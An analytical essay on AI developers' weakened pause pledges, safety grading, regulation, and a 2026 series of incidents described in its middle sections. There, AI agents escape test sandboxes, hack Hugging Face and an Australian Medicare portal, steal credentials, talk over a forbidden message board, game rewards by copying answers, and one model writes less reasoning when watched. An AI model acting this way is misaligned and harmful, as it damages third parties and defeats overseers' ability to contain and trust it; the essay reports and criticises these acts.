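Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't commit to doing so.

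"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose that developers normally triple their computing power in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, and the gain is then

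9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only prevent a slowdown. If a chip shortage halved the speed of progress and AI restored it, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the model still wouldn't meet the threshold on speed. AI could therefore be doing much of the research before either promise to delay applied.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

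Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. It also said that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade governments and other companies that a threshold mattered, and that American politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. As an example, it cited the research institute RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

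Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to add very costly safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive to conclude that the model had not.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Under the policy then in force, crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had, however, already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy did not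 yet require.

The best reply is that a pause would have been a credible signal, because it costs the company money. Williams and Freund think it might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report in which the company admits to unacceptable danger and explains why it is going ahead anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

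After a closer look, though, they came to a mildly favourable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

Honesty about the pause doesn't explain why the replacement promises are so modest. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither commitment would have made it lose the race. Anthropic has since made one change in this direction. From April 2026, the trust could demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Such a review is otherwise compulsory only when the model is highly capable and the report's public version leaves out too much for readers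 to judge.

Anthropic used to promise strong precautions but reserved the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker precautions, which it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. In practice, this replaces something like a fixed limit on risk with a standard that depends on what rivals do.

Anthropic can still be more careful than its policy requires. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It has moved more than 100 additional employees towards safety and security work, and it now waits 14 days before letting a significantly more capable model help improve its successors, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported. But Anthropic chose these steps itself and could reverse them without breaking the kind of promise it used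 to make.

### Whether other companies loosened theirs

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing risk, but All Global News reported that the revision also let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's old policy had a similar escape clause. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

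The panel's charge against Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to assess because the Index's summary quotes neither the old nor the new wording of their pledges.

By late 2026 OpenAI was asking for stricter rules. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as a goal to work towards. OpenAI had said in August that its Preparedness Framework would change, but the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November included no new version.

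On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry. Before building models beyond each agreed threshold, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

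Perplexity is a number, so it is harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model "significantly helps" a novice. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how well they hack or deceive, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests alongside perplexity.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition of its Index, it collected evidence on nine companies and gave it to seven unpaid outside experts, who graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute converts the letter grades to points on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0.

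| Company | Overall (points) | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F | No |
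| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | No |

Companies scored worst on existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could escape human control. According to the institute's summary, no company exceeded a C-, but the highest grade it lists is a D+. Reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They were sceptical of methods that look for bad intentions in a model's internal workings or written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The same objection applies to OpenAI's monitoring if staff can't act on an alert in time.

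The letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by scoring 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. The 1.36-point gap between Google DeepMind, in third place, and xAI, the highest-scoring of the three companies that failed, is much harder to dismiss.

The overall grade is also a poor guide for someone who worries mainly about extinction. It is close to a plain average of the six domain grades, so existential safety counts for about a sixth of it. Nine of the indicators concern current harms, such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, and ten concern how much information a company shares. A company could improve its overall grade considerably by publishing more, without making its models easier to control.

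### How far to trust the grades

The institute that grades the companies also campaigns for AI regulation, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar effort to promote it. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said of the July results that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several prominent members of the panel have serious worries about advanced AI. They include David Krueger, who called for more public discussion in 2023, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

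In a statement about the previous edition, Russell asked companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million (quoted in Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Nobody knows how to prove that for a frontier model, so a reviewer who applied this standard consistently would have to fail every company. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades. But the panel has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic over xAI, which it ranked lower, so the ranking deserves more trust than the letter grades.

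The evidence is mostly company policies, research papers, news reports and the companies' answers to the institute's survey. Reviewers can see that a company has promised to monitor its models, but they usually can't see whether the monitoring works. This favours companies that write a lot about safety. It may also lower the grade of a company that takes precautions in private, though such a company can describe them if it wants credit.

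Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and three of them received failing grades. Not answering may have lowered their scores, but Z.ai did answer and scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. There are too few companies to tell how much answering affects a company's grade. The companies that answer may also be the ones that care most about safety, or about appearing to.

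Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It argued that businesses using its models can build in whatever controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models, and that this is safer than letting a few companies decide everything in private. This defence is reasonable for a bank running a customer service bot, but it doesn't help against someone who downloads the weights to do harm, because he will leave the controls out.

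Williams and Freund consider only Anthropic and give no marks. They agree with the panel about what changed but judge it more kindly. The panel accused the companies of "moving goalposts" and said this had undermined all their safety frameworks, while Williams and Freund think that greater openness makes up for much of the loss. The panel still ranked Anthropic's framework, though weakened, above all the others.

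They also share the panel's main difficulty. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its public reports, so outsiders are largely assessing what the company says about itself.

### What the law requires

Some of these precautions are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted in February. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Williams and Freund add that California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and that the European code requires safety and security reports with similar contents.

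These laws mainly require companies to describe their precautions, leaving them wide freedom to decide how much risk to accept and which safeguards are enough. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but SB 53 as passed in 2025 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises, so weakening a voluntary policy does not necessarily break the law. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

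Even so, legal duties can widen what a company covers. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, has headings for harmful manipulation, loss of control and reporting serious incidents to outsiders. OpenAI had downgraded manipulation in its own framework a year earlier.

The main federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

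## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of at least five cases in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside computer systems without permission. All five happened during tests. Safety frameworks only describe what a company intends to do, so these cases are the best evidence so far of how much care the companies take in practice.

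### The five cases

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from attempting serious attacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to contain the models. They escaped and inferred that the answers to the test might be held by Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They then broke into its systems to get the answers. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and called the incident unprecedented.

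*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, which said the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. People familiar with the matter, cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, thought a talented human would have needed a couple of weeks.

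The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, did less damage than the Hugging Face one but is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had not told the agent to practise attacks, as it had the Hugging Face agents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the agent was looking up figures on Australian health spending for an internal evaluation when the access controls on a government statistics site blocked it. It worked around them, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. The site held mainly spending statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that the agent had reached patients' data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reported that the agent reached four Australian government systems.

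KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the other three. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company declined to name. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking ability. Meta's Muse got into another company's systems while Irregular, a security startup, was testing it. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given the model internet access.

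*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its model Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. This mistake may explain part of Anthropic's trouble. Anthropic also found the model willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

### How long the disclosures took

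| Case | Happened | Developer knew | Those affected heard from the developer | Public heard | First event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Not given | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| Google, three companies | May | By 18 September | Not given | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September | 97 days |
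| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's own disclosure) |
| Meta, one company | Not given | By 5 August | Not given | 5 August | Unknown |

"Not given" means KTVU's list doesn't include the date. The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency, and the dates of the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report. The ranges for Anthropic and Google allow for a first break-in on any day of the month.

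In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the breach on 18 June and OpenAI's email to the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI did not find out what its agent had done until mid-August, about eight weeks after the breach, which is a failure of monitoring. It then chose to wait roughly four more weeks before telling Australia. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

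In July, OpenAI published preliminary findings about the Hugging Face attack one day after realising that its own agents were responsible, and a source told Business Standard that the company had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach there. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early in September, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned it.

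Australia caused some of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it on 11 September, then took four days to alert the country's cyber security authorities and eleven to contact OpenAI. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

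The Hugging Face delays are the shortest in the table, but OpenAI deserves little of the credit. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was affected too. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found signs of a break-in within their own network. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that the attack had come from OpenAI.

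Google's delay of at least 110 days is the hardest to judge because it is unclear when Google learned of the three break-ins. It may have found out in September, which would mean its monitoring was poor but its disclosure was quick, or it may have known in May and kept them from the public all summer. KTVU reported that Google disclosed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Somebody almost certainly knew about them before the newspaper asked, though that person might have worked for one of the three companies.

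### Who found them

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach the same way, but the attack on Hugging Face had prompted its search. KTVU doesn't say who first noticed Google's or Meta's cases.

Much of this seems to have come out because Hugging Face's security staff were alert. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta's came six days after that. The link to Hugging Face is documented only for the Medicare case, and for the other two it is inferred from the timing. Still, if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might not have heard of any of these cases that summer.

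Outsiders can also detect an intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible. In September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI. A developer has the logs that could settle such a question, so a victim often depends on the developer to come forward.

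### The warnings OpenAI missed

By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to prevent it, Metz and Stone reported. An internal team noticed this and also saw an agent using an improvised message board, which gave agents a forbidden way to communicate. The Medicare breach came after this first warning, on 18 June. The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm that staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The people on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

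The May warning was clear, even allowing for hindsight and for the plenty of false alarms that a company running this many tests presumably gets. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to contain models whose other safeguards it had removed, and its own staff had watched agents get out. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

On 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone public, the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, Sabin reported. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool meant to catch intruders.

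OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argues, based on tests run after the Hugging Face attack, that the safeguards then on OpenAI's commercial products would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI had safeguards that worked and turned them off for one of its most hazardous tests. It had a legitimate reason, because a hacking test run with the safeguards on reveals little about what a model could do without them. But engineers who must remove one safeguard normally strengthen another first. OpenAI removed these while its monitoring still missed some runs in which models used tools, and it tightened the sandbox only after the attack.

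Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the same kind of safety filter blocked its requests, so its staff used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard.

OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received the reward for completing the task. A better sandbox would contain such an agent without removing its tendency to look for weaknesses.

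### What OpenAI paused

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, and then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

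OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the pause, partly to check the new safeguards, and moved safety research into the secured environments first. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after deciding that the run met its new security requirements. A few smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it announced the restart on 1 September.

Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, did well in the company's own tests. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its commercial safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

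Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

These findings weaken OpenAI's result without cancelling it. Suppose Astra recognised half of the cheating tests and behaved well only in those, while cheating as often as its predecessor in the rest. It would then have cheated in about

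0.5 × 56% = 28%

of all tests, and OpenAI saw no attempts at all. So Astra probably had improved, unless these particular tests were much easier to recognise than most. But an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol does not establish that the model was safe enough to release.

OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting the large run. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) still described the pause as a delay in training and gave no date for its end.

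News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's greater ability against its unauthorised behaviour. This was the year's clearest act of restraint, because OpenAI gave up the launch of a product it had already built and scheduled, while pausing a training run may delay a developer by only a few weeks. Earlier that month, critics had pointed out that none of the companies calling for a slower pace had named a model that would arrive later. OpenAI now had one, although it held the model back because of how it behaved in tests and not to slow the field.

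### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks and covered the training environments it considered riskiest. It followed the break-ins the company had disclosed at the end of July. Anthropic used the time to build a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Nolan reported that about 150 product engineers had begun moving to security work in April, well before the public knew of any break-in.

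OpenAI and Anthropic described their summer pauses largely in retrospect. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own at the end of that month. At the time, nobody outside the companies could check which work had stopped and which had moved elsewhere.

Anthropic's November measures were different because no accident prompted them. On 30 November the company said it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called this a significant concession, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

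Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Taking these people off capability work slows it directly, so the transfers may matter as much as the delay. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is an impressive amount of repair work, but it also means that a company with a reputation for care had been running systems with thousands of unfixed security issues. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

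As a trial, Anthropic is waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had suggested. The wait gives staff some time to examine the model first, but it does not prevent recursive self-improvement.

The announced delay applies only to pretraining, so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but ABC News and Lotz mention only the pretraining delay. Scripps noted that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most powerful ones.

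Six weeks also has to be set against how fast the company is now moving. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose the delay stopped every kind of progress for six weeks of a year. The remaining 46 weeks at double speed would still bring

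46 × 2 = 92

weeks' worth of progress at the old rate, which is 77% more than the 52 weeks' worth of a normal year. Since other work continues during the delay, the real effect is probably smaller. Anthropic is slower than it would otherwise have been, but still much faster than it was in 2025.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after it went public. One day's trading proves little, and the harm Amodei worries about, losing ground to rivals, would take longer to appear.

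### Failure or self-correction

Critics can read the year as a series of failures that developers got away with. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US anti-hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

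Defenders can answer that companies that cared nothing about safety would not have searched 141,000 old test runs for their own misconduct, published the embarrassing results and held back a finished model. They can also point out that OpenAI's September incident became public within five days, while the Medicare breach took 97. That is a real improvement, but the September incident involved consulting a chatbot, which is much less embarrassing to admit than breaking into a government's health portal.

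Both accounts are largely right about what happened. Precautions failed in the spring and early summer, and the companies then improved them. People still disagree about whether the companies would have done so without outside pressure, and whether the improvements work.

The evidence on outside pressure mostly favours the critics. The summer pauses followed public scandals and an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI. Nolan quoted a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who hoped that next time companies would pace themselves before anyone lost control of anything. Anthropic's November delay is the main exception, if Amodei is right that no incident or credible concern lay behind it, though it too came after months of pressure over AI safety. A better test would be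 whether a developer reports a break-in within days when no outsider has noticed it. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when the developer first learned of the break-in, and the table gives an exact or approximate date for this only in OpenAI's two cases.

Whether the improvements work is partly a statistical question, and a few quiet months cannot answer it. Anthropic's review found break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 runs. If each took a single run, that is a rate of 1 in 47,000. Suppose Anthropic then changed nothing and carried out another 141,000 runs. It would expect three more break-ins, and the chance of seeing none would be

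e⁻³ ≈ 5%

So Anthropic would need about that many runs without an incident before anyone could be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. A company that reports no new incidents has shown very little unless it also publishes how many runs it checked. More capable models also make the comparison harder, because they may escape a sandbox that contained earlier models.

OpenAI could provide faster evidence by publishing how often its new monitoring raises serious alerts and how often staff stop a run in response. Outsiders could then see whether the decision of 27 June would go differently today.

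Outsiders would also need to know what a pause stops. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Its example is a company that uses 64% for research to make AI more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, with most of the rest going to safeguards or standing idle. If the company paused its largest run, a sharp drop in the 64% would show that it had cut back capability research, while little change would show that it had moved the chips to other research of the same kind. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

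Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". January will be a small test of how well Anthropic's delay fits that description. The company itself will decide whether its safety work has progressed enough to begin pretraining, and a further delay would reduce its lead further.

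## Reasons given for not slowing down

The reason developers and governments give most often for not slowing down is that they would lose the lead. Others say that the danger is exaggerated, that delay would lead to deaths, or that delay would achieve nothing. Amodei has argued both for and against slowing down, and he still cites competition as a reason against a complete pause.

### Handing the lead to someone careless

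The argument from competition is that a careful developer that slows down would give up money and influence without making anyone safer. It is based on the assumptions that rivals will continue regardless, that they will overtake the developer, and that they take less care. Countries can reason the same way about each other.

Suppose two firms are racing to build the most capable AI. A firm that leads alone gets 100, and if they tie, each gets 50. A firm that rushes will beat a careful one, but each firm that rushes adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which both firms lose 200. The table gives the average result for one firm.

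| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | −20 |
| Firm rushes | 80 | 10 |

A lone rusher gets 100 minus 10% of 200, which is 80. Its rival wins nothing and faces the same risk of disaster, so it gets −20. If both rush, they split the prize and face a 20% chance of disaster, which leaves them 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were careful.

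The result depends on how much the firms mind the disaster. Call its cost to each firm D. Rushing against a careful rival pays if

100 − 0.1D > 50

and rushing against a rival that also rushes pays if

50 − 0.2D > −0.1D

Both conditions hold only while D is below 500, which is five times the whole prize. If the firms count the disaster as worse than that, each does better by being careful whatever its rival does, and the dilemma disappears without a treaty.

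An executive who expects to die along with everyone else should put D far above 500. The company's shareholders may not, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The firms also have to agree about the danger. A firm that thinks rushing adds only a 1% chance of disaster will rush unless D exceeds 5,000, so the most optimistic developer tends to set the pace.

### A model of the race

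Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a fuller model with any number of teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster.

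Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected value of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Cutting safety is worthwhile whenever the leader's s is above Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ / e

or full safety, if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams disliked each other's victories half as much, it would be 60%. With an enmity of 0.1 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

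Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because it narrows the capability gap between the best two. When enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Oddly, disaster is less likely when teams know less about capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows exactly how much safety to give up. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster falls to 50% with two teams and to 80% with five.

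This finding counts against openness about capability, but the model does not cover other kinds of openness, and its teams cannot make agreements. If outsiders could verify how much care each developer takes, one developer could promise to be careful for as long as the others were, and that kind of openness might well reduce the danger. The percentages come from invented inputs, so they are not predictions about real companies. The model is useful for showing that a developer with a lead can give up some of it to be more careful, and that hostility between the leaders makes them less willing to do so.

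### Whether rivals would really take over

Amodei applies the argument to countries. In November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If that is right, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. That is a serious loss, but it also means that American developers have some room to slow down while staying ahead.

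Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. He particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. A company that follows can copy methods that have already worked, so if the leaders slow down, their followers may slow down too. The argument from competition depends on a rival overtaking the leaders and continuing at the same speed. The evidence that Chinese developers have kept close doesn't establish that they would do so.

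Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Someone who objects to a pause only because of competition should say yes. Amodei probably wouldn't, since he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains the basis for that belief.

### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to the race is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful developer's practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

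In the two-firm example, a firm loses 30 by being careful, whether its rival is careful (50 instead of 80) or not (−20 instead of 10). If a reputation for care brought in more than 30 in talent and sales, almost a third of the value of sole leadership, both firms would choose to be careful. Such a reputation may well attract some excellent engineers to Anthropic, but it would need to attract a great many to be worth that much.

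Some evidence suggests that rivals follow when one company makes a safety commitment. When Anthropic promised in September to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI said almost immediately that it would do the same. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment, but adds that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because of the cost, the inconvenience and the need to protect intellectual property.

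His main objection is that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic pushes other companies not only to copy its precautions but also to build more capable models. He thinks the precautions are "woefully inadequate" even at their best, so they don't justify the added competition. Amodei partly agrees. He says that the race to the top on precautions works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks a company can also have some influence from behind.

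The concession that Anthropic could have most of its influence from second place weakens the case for leading. If that is true, Anthropic should be willing to fall back when the danger is high. Its defenders can answer that the field would have moved nearly as fast over the past six years without it, though nobody can test that claim.

### What rivals released during the delay

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists several models that other developers launched that month, while Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run.

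| Date | Developer | Models released |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* noted that Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. It replaced a model that Google had introduced only on 1 October. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after pausing the training of its most capable models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI had therefore extended its monitoring.

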